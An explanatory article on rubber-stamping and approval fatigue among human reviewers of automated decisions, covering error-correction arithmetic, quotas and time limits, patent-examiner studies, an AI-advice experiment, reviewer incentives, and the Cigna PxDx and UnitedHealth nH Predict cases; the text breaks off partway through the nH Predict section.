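# Rubber-stamping and approval fatigue in human review of automated decisions

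## What a human review step does and how to tell whether it works

In human review of automated decisions, software produces a decision, a warning or a proposed action, and a person can accept or reverse it. The reviewer may be a moderator looking at a post that a classifier has flagged for removal, an underwriter with a credit score, a fraud analyst with a list of alerts, or a doctor employed by an insurer to confirm refusals of payment. Ordinary users have become reviewers too, now that AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) ask permission before running a command. Legislators and companies count on these people to catch the software's mistakes.

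A common complaint about human reviewers is that they accept whatever the machine produces. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means accepting a decision without an examination that could have led to a different answer. Approval fatigue is a narrower term for the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests repeat. A reviewer who never looked properly at even the first case is rubber-stamping, but doesn't have approval fatigue.

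The difference between a review and a rubber stamp matters legally. In its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as "solely automated" if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Special safeguards then apply if the decision significantly affects someone. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Checking for it is difficult because a reviewer who reads a file for ten minutes and agrees can leave the same log entry as one who agrees without opening it.

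### One case from start to finish

For example, US health insurers use prior authorization to decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment. If a physician requests 14 sessions of physical therapy after a hip operation, the insurer's software might compare the request with the coverage rules and recommend a refusal. That recommendation then goes into a queue.

When the case comes up, the insurer's doctor sees the recommendation, perhaps a reason or a confidence score, and a link to the medical file. The doctor can accept the recommendation by letting the refusal stand, or override it by granting the sessions. Acceptance means leaving the machine's output as it is, whether that output is a yes (run this command) or a no (deny this claim). Handle time is the time the doctor spends on the case, or is allowed to spend under the insurer's rules.

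Then the letter goes out and the decision takes effect. Someone may review the case again months later if an auditor pulls it from the log or the patient appeals.

### Which cases a person sees, and when

The insurer in this example sends every refusal to a doctor. Many organisations cannot afford that, so a person reviews only a sample or the cases that software flags.

When reviewers see only the outputs that the software flags, they never see the errors it fails to flag. If the flags cover 40% of the errors and the reviewer catches half of those, the review step catches 20% of all errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a human, because systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities.

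Fraud and money-laundering analysts work almost entirely on flagged cases. The false-alert share is the share of their alerts that turn out to be harmless. People in the field often call this the false-positive rate, but in statistics that term means the share of harmless transactions that set off an alert. For example, if a bank handles a million harmless transactions and its software raises 1,000 alerts, 950 of them harmless, the false-alert share is 95% and the statistical false-positive rate is under 0.1%.

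A reviewer who checks a random 10% of decisions can directly correct only about 10% of the errors, however careful the check. The sample is mainly useful for estimating the machine's error rate. The EDPS adds that sampling is retrospective, so harm may already have happened, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the ICO's draft as saying that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient human involvement.

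The other choice is when to review. A reviewer who acts before the decision takes effect can prevent the harm, but everyone has to wait. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI in software security, separates a person "in the loop", who approves each action, from a person "on the loop", who sets limits in advance, can halt the machine while it acts within them, and audits a sample afterwards. Ghanem would choose between them mostly by whether the action can be reversed. Software can block a suspicious network address without approval if the block expires automatically. Refusing a course of therapy is less suited to later review, because a successful appeal does not undo the weeks the patient spent without treatment.

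Some laws provide for human review of a fully automated decision only when the affected person asks for it. This means the review must be started by someone whom the decision may already have harmed, and who may not know they have the right to ask.

### What overrides add and remove

Three quantities describe how a review step performs. Prevalence, p, is the share of reviewed cases that contain what the reviewer is meant to find. For most reviewers that is a wrong machine output, and the formulas below use p for the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong. (A fraud analyst looks for real fraud among the alerts, so prevalence in an alert queue usually means the share of alerts that are real fraud.) The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reverses. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer reverses.

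Out of N cases, pN are wrong, and the reviewer reverses phN of those. The remaining (1 − p)N are right, and the reviewer reverses (1 − p)fN of them by mistake. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the override rate, the number of overrides per case reviewed:

override rate = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Reversing a wrong output removes an error. Reversing a right one creates an error. Net error correction, the errors removed minus the errors introduced, is therefore, per case:

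net error correction = p·h − (1 − p)·f

This assumes a yes-or-no decision. When more than two answers are possible, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so h should count only reversals that produce the right answer.

The two formulas contain the same two terms. The override rate adds them and net error correction subtracts one from the other, which is why a log of overrides is such poor evidence of quality. Suppose that 3% of a machine's outputs are wrong and that a reviewer accepts 97% of them. The acceptance rate looks damning, yet it is exactly what a perfect reviewer would produce. It is also what much worse reviewers would produce:

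| Reviewer | Catch rate (h) | False override rate (f) | Override rate | Errors removed per 1,000 cases | Errors added per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 3% | 30 | 0 |
| Middling | 50% | 1.55% | 3% | 15 | 15 |
| Overrides at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0.9 | 29.1 |

A reviewer can easily look effective while removing almost no errors. In a second example, 1,000 cases have 2% of outputs wrong, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 1%. The reviewer reverses 10 of the 20 wrong outputs and 9.8 of the 980 right ones. That makes about 20 overrides, which matches the 20 errors a manager would expect, but the number of errors falls by only 0.2.

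When the machine is wrong 2% of the time, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so the reviewer has to be 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to break even. In general, review reduces errors only if h/f exceeds (1 − p)/p, where h and f are the shares of wrong and right outputs that the reviewer overrides and p is the machine's error rate. The break-even ratio rises as the machine improves, from 4 at an error rate of 20% to 49 at 2%.

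Errors also differ in cost. Write A for the harm from a wrong output that stands, and B for the harm from a right output that the reviewer reverses. The weighted version is:

net benefit per case = p·h·A − (1 − p)·f·B

If A is ten times B, the reviewer who barely reduced the total number of errors provides a net benefit of about 90 units of B per 1,000 cases. If B is three times A, the same reviewer does a net harm of about 19 units of A. Which case applies depends on the field and on the direction of the mistake. Holding up a legitimate card payment annoys a customer, while missing a breast cancer can kill a patient. The reviewer's wages are an additional cost in both cases.

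Policymakers have mostly assumed that the balance is positive. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that they assume people can correct algorithms, which the evidence does not show. People do override algorithms, but typically in the wrong cases. In his view, such policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and shift the blame for harm onto front-line staff. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to cases in which operators did identify machine errors, and Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of its errors. Such cases show that h is above zero, but determining whether the balance is positive also requires counting the false overrides.

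### Why override rates and appeals prove little by themselves

A high agreement rate is a reason to question human review, but it does not by itself show that the review is failing. Green found guidance from the ICO and a former working party of EU data protection authorities warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. In an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases, and the EDPS cites this as a reason to ask how independent their judgement was. That rate could reflect excellent work if the system were right 95% of the time, but if it were right 70% of the time, the officers would have let at least 25 wrong recommendations stand in every 100 cases.

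Rewarding reviewers for disagreeing would make things worse. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) sensibly advises that a system which needs frequent human intervention should not be in production. If an organisation followed this advice and also wanted its reviewers to disagree often, they could do so only by overriding correct decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly says that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends qualitative reviews of cases alongside the rate.

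The override rate is more useful once someone has independently measured the machine's error rate, because the catch rate can be no higher than the override rate divided by that error rate. If the machine errs 3% of the time and a reviewer overrides 1% of its outputs, the reviewer catches at most a third of the errors, even if every override is correct. But an override rate of 3% would not show that the catch rate is high, since the reviewer may be overriding correct outputs.

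A reviewer can go many cases without an override and still be reviewing. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, with no false overrides, the chance of no override in 1,000 cases is about 60%. Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing, which is too strong for small samples.

Appeals look like better evidence, since they bring a fresh decision. The figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people, show the difficulty. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a US health policy research organisation, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully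 or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. (The data cover all refusals, whether or not software had a part in them.)

The reversal rate of four in five applies only to refusals that were appealed. Multiplying it by the share of refusals appealed shows that insurers reversed about 9% of all refusals. Nobody re-examined the 88.5% that were not appealed, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true share of mistaken refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. People who appeal are also not a random sample. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that some people don't appeal because they do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. Others presumably expect to lose. A reversal may also mean only that the original request was missing paperwork, in which case the first reviewer may have been right based on the file at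 the time. And patients have no reason to appeal a mistaken approval, so appeals don't reveal those errors.

The rules of the appeal also matter. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (the privately run part of the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federally run marketplace for individual insurance. Medicare Advantage insurers must pass every refusal they uphold to an outside body, and the health department's inspector general has suggested that this leads them to look harder at the first appeal. Insurers may also publish percentages without counts, so a reported 0% can mean either that every appeal failed or that there were none.

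### Measurements that can show rubber-stamping

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that someone places in the reviewer's queue. Seeding wrong outputs measures the catch rate directly, and seeding right ones measures the false override rate. Security screening has long used seeded cases. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. The EDPS checklist includes similar injections, on the condition that they do not affect real people.

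A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 seeded errors has a true catch rate somewhere between roughly 30% and 70%. Seeded errors may also be easier to catch than the machine's own. Ghanem proposes checking this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. If the reviewer misses 20% of planted errors and the ratio is 2, they miss 40% of the machine's errors, so the seeded test overstated their catch rate.

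A low catch rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a diligent reviewer can miss a hard error. Testing the same reviewers without the machine, which is also on the checklist, helps distinguish the two. If reviewers find an error unaided but accept the same kind of error in the machine's output, they have the skill to catch it and aren't using it.

Blind re-review doesn't require planted cases. A second person decides a real case without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's answer, because a checker who sees the earlier decision can also approve it without scrutiny. The sample has to include cases where the first reviewer accepted the machine's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing these acceptances because every missed error is by definition among them, so an audit of overrides alone will never find one.

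Such audits need to be large. In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer accepted about 980 outputs, of which 10 were wrong. A 10% sample of the accepted outputs, the rate the EDPS checklist gives as an example, would contain one missed error on average. A second reviewer with a false override rate of 1% would also contest about one correct decision in that sample, so each disagreement needs a third review before it counts against either reviewer.

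Handle time is the easiest measurement to take, but it can only identify reviews that are too fast. If competent people need six minutes to read a certain kind of file and a reviewer regularly decides such files in fifteen seconds, the reviewer is not reading them. The comparison has to be between similar cases. To take the EDPS's example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Some files can also be decided quickly because they contain one decisive fact on the first page. A long handle time doesn't show that the reviewer read the file, since the clock also runs while the file sits open and the reviewer does something else.

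## How quotas and time limits per case lead to default acceptance

A reviewer who decides six-minute files in fifteen seconds may be careless, but it may also be that the queue leaves only fifteen seconds per file. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that must check growing volumes of AI-generated material, writes the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

The reviewer time needed in a given period is the number of cases multiplied by the time each case needs at the depth the institution requires. When this exceeds the reviewer time available, even conscientious reviewers must leave some cases unexamined or examine some less thoroughly.

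Suppose a reviewer works seven hours a day and needs 12 minutes to read a file properly. The reviewer can examine 35 files a day. If 70 arrive, reading them all properly would take 14 hours.

### What gives way when the queue is too long

The organisation can let a backlog build up. In this example it grows by 35 files a day, so after 20 working days 700 files are waiting, or another 20 days' work. The organisation can also hire a second reviewer, or send fewer files to review by raising the threshold at which the software flags a case. Or the reviewer can spend six minutes on files that need twelve.

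A daily quota of 70 files rules out a backlog but adds no staff, so only the depth of review can change. The managers who set the quota may never have discussed depth, but completing 70 cases in 420 minutes limits reviewers to an average of six minutes per case.

Six minutes is only an average. The reviewer could read 31 files in full, which takes 372 minutes, and glance at the other 39 for a minute each. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in files read in full and none in the rest, and the 31 files are chosen at random, the overall catch rate falls from 60% to about 27%. A reviewer who can tell from the first page which files look suspicious will lose less, so the damage from a quota depends partly on how well the reviewer chooses which files to read in full.

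If 5% of the machine's outputs are wrong, 70 files contain 3.5 errors on average. Leaving false overrides aside, a reviewer with time to read everything would reverse 2.1 of them a day, and one under the quota about 0.9. The override log would therefore show overrides falling by more than half, as it would if the machine had improved. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors their reviewers detect, while undetected errors grow as volume exceeds capacity.

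Hiring solves the problem if the volume is stable. Naito argues that it only delays the overload where the load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity once postpones the overload by 2.6 years. The argument is meant for places where anyone can submit material and AI makes submitting easy, and it doesn't apply where an institution controls its own caseload. One of Naito's examples is the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number; the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and L is hard to estimate because people get faster with practice and there is no agreed standard for how much reading is enough.

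### The quickest answer to record

Reviewers who are short of time lean towards acceptance because it takes less time to record than an override. The shortage alone would make them less accurate, but they might err in both directions. If acceptance takes one click and an override needs ten minutes of written reasons, a reviewer with six overrides a day spends an hour writing them up. Under a quota, this leaves an hour less for reading other files.

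The quickest answer depends on how the employer has set up the work. If a reviewer's screen shows a finished decision and a confirm button, accepting the decision is quickest. For a fraud analyst, it is often quickest to close the alert as harmless, which reverses the machine's flag, so a hurried analyst overrides the machine by default. An insurer's doctor may find it quickest to refuse a request if someone has already drafted the refusal, and to approve it if not. Content moderators, who often have daily targets, also have some options that take less time than others.

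A quota pushes reviewers toward accepting the automated decision only when agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. This is usually the case when software prepares the decision and the person just has to confirm it.

### Patent examiners before and after a promotion

The strongest causal evidence comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners review inventors' applications, not the outputs of a machine, so the evidence is about time limits in expert review generally. The default is to accept, because US law presumes that an application qualifies for a patent, and an examiner must grant it unless they can state a reason for rejecting it. Granting is also quicker, because the notice needs almost no justification. Even a vague rejection takes longer to write, and the applicant will probably respond, which returns the file to the examiner.

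Examiners have a quota of credits, which the office strongly encourages them to meet every two weeks. They can earn at most two credits per application. The hours allotted to each application depend on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest, the same grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours. In interviews for a consultancy report that the office commissioned in 2010, examiners consistently asked for more time.

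Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions as a natural experiment. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that reached a decision between 2002 and 2012. Their regressions compare each examiner across grades, which removes permanent differences in strictness between examiners. Supervisors assign applications within a technology group more or less at random, so promoted examiners should not get better applications than before. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at two features that examiners cannot influence, the applicant's size and whether the applicant had already filed abroad, and found little or no change with promotion.

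They looked at four outcomes. The first was whether the examiner granted the patent. The second was how much the examiner's rejections relied on obviousness, the objection that an invention is too small a step beyond what people already knew. Obviousness rejections are especially slow to prepare because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. The third, a rough measure of search effort, was the share of earlier work cited in a granted patent that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. The fourth, for inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, was whether both foreign offices allowed the patent. Those offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application.

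| Outcome | Sample average | Change from grade 7 to grade 14 | Same change, controlling for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Share of rejection grounds that are obviousness | 45% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | 55% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44% | not reported | −7.0 points |

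The last row is the most relevant to errors because it shows that success abroad fell as the grant rate rose. If senior examiners had only stopped rejecting good applications, the extra patents would have done as well abroad as the others. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that foreign offices are an imperfect benchmark, and a patent that fails in Europe may still be valid in the United States.

The main rival explanation is that examiners are supervised less as they are promoted. They begin to sign off on some of their own decisions in the upper part of grade 13 and on all of them at grade 14, so they might be putting in less effort. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rise at the earlier promotions, where formal supervision stays the same, though they concede that supervisors may informally relax their oversight. They add that obviousness rejections, which are the most sensitive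 to time, fall the most. This second reply is weak, because an examiner who was shirking would presumably also drop the most laborious work first.

Their third reply is stronger. Examiners' grant rates fall the longer they stay in a grade, and by the ninth year at grade 14 an examiner's rate is more than five points lower than just after the promotion. Looser supervision would explain this decline only if supervisors became stricter again later, but the decline is what we would expect if examiners gradually learned to work within the shorter time.

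Frakes and Wasserman (2020) followed up with a study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, using the exact day of each examiner's promotion. They separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as the dosage form. The European office allowed about 84% of the secondary patents in their sample. That share was 8.7 percentage points lower in the year after a promotion than in the year before, and it returned to its old level by about the end of that year. They found no effect for active-ingredient patents, but the sample had only 624 of them. Examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures and fairly clear rules for judging them, so the shorter time may still have been enough for these reviews.

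In 2010 the office also gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the validity measure for secondary patents rose. Examiners' grades didn't change, which is evidence against supervision as the explanation. But the office revised its credit and appraisal rules in the same year, which may also have affected the measure.

The patent studies show that when an employer gives reviewers less time per case, they search less and choose the default answer more often, and that some of the additional default answers are probably wrong. The studies do not show rubber-stamping in the strict sense, because an examiner with ten or twenty hours per application is still examining it.

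### Four minutes per case at Cigna

The health insurer Cigna allowed a few minutes per case. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a medical director there from 2005 to 2022. She decided cases that nurses had marked for refusal or were unsure about, so her account concerns recommendations from people. It is separate from PxDx, the Cigna program through which doctors refused certain claims in bulk.

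Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a monthly spreadsheet that compared their output. The spreadsheets for January and February 2022, which the reporters obtained, listed a handle time of four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and two to five for most drug requests. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors actually took, but Day and others understood them as maximums.

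The spreadsheets also listed a percentage for each doctor. Cigna would not explain how it calculated this figure, so the reporters tried multiplying the number of cases of each type by the handle time for that type, adding up the results and dividing by the hours worked. This matched the figures for 87% of the doctors, and came within one or two points for all but one of the rest. Cigna said that the copy of the spreadsheet and calculations based on it might be inaccurate, but did not say where. It described the figure as the share of time spent on medical judgement rather than meetings or training.

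If the formula is right, a doctor who clears 60 prior authorizations in eight hours, at eight minutes each, scores 50%. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. At the 2022 handle times, scoring 70% requires clearing 84 prior authorizations in eight hours, or one every five minutes and 43 seconds.

Day says she was slow because she read the files and found mistakes in them. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, when the patient's injury was to the hip and the scan was needed. A reviewer who read only the recommendation would not have caught the error. She says colleagues who kept pace pasted in the nurse's prepared refusal text and moved on, a habit known inside the company as "click and close". The reporters independently found a second former medical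 director who also described the practice.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said that it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and that it had never heard of "click and close". It said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, though managers might discuss the figure with a doctor who was far out of line with peers. It denied that pay depended on handle times, but in a 2019 email Day's manager had named transaction volume as one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna also argued that pressure for speed could not favour refusals, because "it would be far quicker to approve all claims".

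Both sides could be right about the timing. A refusal takes longer than an approval if the doctor researches and writes it, but may take less time if the doctor pastes it in. Handle times broken down by outcome would help settle the question, but the article reports none. It also gives no figure for how many refusals were wrong. Day asked how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, but says nobody would tell her. Her account is good evidence that some doctors felt pressed to accept recommendations without reading them, but it doesn't show how often they did so or what harm this did to patients.

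### Time pressure in an experiment with AI advice

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested the effect on people advised by an AI. Participants recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice straight away and others only after giving a first answer. To create time pressure, the researchers used a countdown for the whole session and a second clock with a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which participants could exceed without penalty.

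The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that a participant followed. This is roughly one minus the catch rate.

Their first experiment, with 159 participants, switched the clocks on and off in five-minute blocks. Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. One reason may be that people kept up the faster pace after the clocks were switched off. In the second experiment, 316 new participants worked for 20 minutes either with or without the clocks. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 41% without time pressure and 59% with it, and the average time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds. Among those who answered before seeing the advice, overreliance rose only from 36% to 44%.

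When the AI's advice was shown first, time pressure lowered accuracy only from 77% to 74%, counting an inferior medicine as half right. Among people without any AI, accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The AI alone scored 70%, so following it was a fairly sensible response to time pressure. But the reviewers also added less to its accuracy, about four points instead of seven, and a less accurate AI would have pulled them down further.

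In an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues discuss, people who had already answered usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. This still fits the idea that people under time pressure choose the quickest answer, because leaving their first answer alone is quicker than changing it.

The puzzles required no expertise, all the necessary information was on the screen, and nobody's job was at stake. We don't know how far the 18-point increase carries over to a doctor or an underwriter who works under a quota for years.

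### Other explanations for the same pattern

The patent studies identify a causal effect, but in work that doesn't involve a machine. The alien experiment also identifies a causal effect, and it does involve a machine, but the task isn't a real job. Day's testimony describes a real job but doesn't measure errors. None of these sources tests professionals who review software's decisions under a quota, but together they make it reasonable to infer that quotas raise default acceptance in that setting.

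Reviewers would rarely override an accurate system, however much time they had. A manager who sees that they change only one decision in a hundred might conclude that they can work faster, and set a quota. Fast queues and high acceptance rates would then occur together even though the quota had not caused the acceptance. Comparing departments with different quotas has the same problem, because employers presumably set the shortest time limits for the easiest cases.

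Reviewers may also miss errors because the errors are rare, since people tend to overlook things that seldom appear even when they have time to look. Some reviewers see only the software's summary and never get the file, so they cannot discover that the injury was to the hip, even with twelve minutes instead of six.

An employer could investigate why reviewers accept so many automated decisions by giving a random half of them twice the time per case and planting the same errors in both groups' queues. If the group with more time catches more errors, the time limit was part of the problem. If both groups catch nearly all of them, the acceptance rate is probably high because the machine is usually right. If both groups catch few, more time will not help, and the employer should first check whether reviewers can open the case file.

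## When disagreeing costs the reviewer more than agreeing

Even a reviewer who has the file and enough time to read it needs a reason to do so. The reviewer does the work of looking for errors and faces any trouble that follows an override, while the benefit of finding an error usually goes to somebody else, such as a patient or a jobseeker.

### When checking pays

Let g be what finding an error is worth to the reviewer personally, e the effort of one check, and k the cost to the reviewer of overriding the machine. As before, p is the share of outputs that are wrong, and h here is the share of those errors that a check would reveal. Checking a case pays for the reviewer only if

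p·h·g > e + p·h·k

The left side is the chance of finding an error multiplied by the gain from finding it. On the right, the reviewer makes the effort in every case but pays the penalty only after finding something. Dividing by p·h gives a more useful form:

g > e/(p·h) + k

Reviewers have an incentive to look for errors only if the personal benefit of finding one outweighs the effort of all the checks it takes to find it, plus the penalty for overriding the decision.

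Suppose a caseworker needs 10 minutes to check an automated decision, 5% of the decisions are wrong, and a check reveals 80% of the errors. The caseworker then finds an error in 4% of checks, or one for every 250 minutes of checking. Each override also takes 30 minutes of paperwork. One override in 20 later turns out to be a mistake and brings a reprimand, which the caseworker would work 40 extra hours to avoid. The risk of a reprimand is therefore equivalent to 5% of 40 hours, or 120 minutes, of extra work per override. Altogether, finding and correcting one error is equivalent to 400 minutes of work for the caseworker, or nearly seven hours.

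| Share of decisions that are wrong | Checking time per error found | Penalty per override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 minutes | 150 minutes | 213 minutes |
| 5% | 250 minutes | 150 minutes | 400 minutes |
| 1% | 1,250 minutes | 150 minutes | 1,400 minutes |

Removing the penalty for disagreeing makes the most difference when the machine is often wrong. When errors are rare, most of the burden on the reviewer comes from checking the decisions.

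The check may still be well worth doing. At £30 an hour, the 280 minutes of checking and paperwork cost £140, while a wrong refusal might cost the applicant £1,000. But the saving goes to the applicant. The caseworker may gain the satisfaction of putting something right, the respect of colleagues, and protection from blame if the error would otherwise have come to light. That protection is worth little where few people appeal.

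The penalty also matters after the check. Once the caseworker has found an error, the effort of checking is already spent, so whether they correct it depends only on whether g exceeds k. If it doesn't, the caseworker will let even an obvious error stand, and allowing more time per case will not help.

No reviewer actually calculates this sum, and some check because they think it is their job, even when doing so counts against them. Debby Day, who kept reading files at Cigna despite her productivity score, seems to have been one of them. The condition describes only the direction of the pressure on reviewers and what makes it stronger.

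### What makes an override expensive

Employers can increase the penalty for disagreeing without meaning to. They may ask for written reasons only for overrides, or require a supervisor to countersign each override, which takes a second person's time and draws attention to the reviewer. They may also score reviewers on how often they agree with the machine or, as in some content moderation work, with a reference answer, so a correct override can count as a mistake.

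Blame can have the same effect even without a formal rule. When a reviewer accepts a wrong output, part of the blame falls on the software and whoever bought it, but a reviewer who overrides a correct output takes all the blame.

There is a case for making overrides take more effort than approvals. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book from Spain's Interior Ministry about the VioGén police risk scores, criticises unstructured professional judgement as opaque and inconsistent between assessors. It cites research that recommends keeping such judgement out of statistical estimates. It also describes a compromise in which professionals may adjust the score up or down but must give reasons.

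Requiring reviewers to write reasons for an override improves the review step if it mainly deters overrides made on a hunch, because the false override rate then falls faster than the catch rate. If it deters good and bad overrides equally, reviewers introduce fewer errors but also correct fewer.

### Cigna's PxDx

Incentives matter only if the reviewer could have reached a different answer, which takes time, information about the case and the authority to change the result. The doctors who signed denials under Cigna's PxDx system seem to have lacked at least the time and the information.

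Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system uses a list of the tests and procedures the company accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim arrives after treatment, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for refusal as not medically necessary. A medical director, who is a doctor employed by Cigna, then signs the refusals electronically in batches. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described the system in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. One former Cigna doctor told them that signing 50 refusals took 10 seconds.

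Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the four minutes per case that Cigna listed for a prior authorization, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 60 doctors. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

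Since the doctors signed in batches, they may not have looked at individual claims at all, so the 1.2 seconds doesn't measure how long they spent looking at each one. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

Cigna's savings depended on reviewers not reading the files. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so the company had been paying small claims without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would lead to about 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. The company would have lost money if each refusal had required a review costing a few hundred dollars.

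A doctor who signs without seeing the patient's file removes almost no errors and adds almost none, so the outcome depended on the list. Muney defended the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Nobody has published an error rate, so he may be right about most of them. But this defends an automated decision and gives no reason for a doctor to sign it. Insurance laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a medical refusal.

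The list was sometimes wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx refusal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, which it approves automatically if the codes are correct, and that PxDx doesn't deny anyone care because it applies only after treatment. In a later statement to ProPublica, it objected to the impression that it used PxDx for all claims and said that it passed any savings on to its clients. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that doctors could refuse payment without examining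 the case, but repeatedly declined to say more. None of its other points explains what a doctor examines before signing.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the suit continue. He also found that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, though he allowed them to amend it (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). Three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

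By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dismissed a third. Later that month, in a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides asked the court to set 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification, which decides whether they can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial is currently scheduled for November 2027. The court has not yet ruled on whether signing refusals in batches counts as a review.

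### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth faces a similar suit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The tool comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length.

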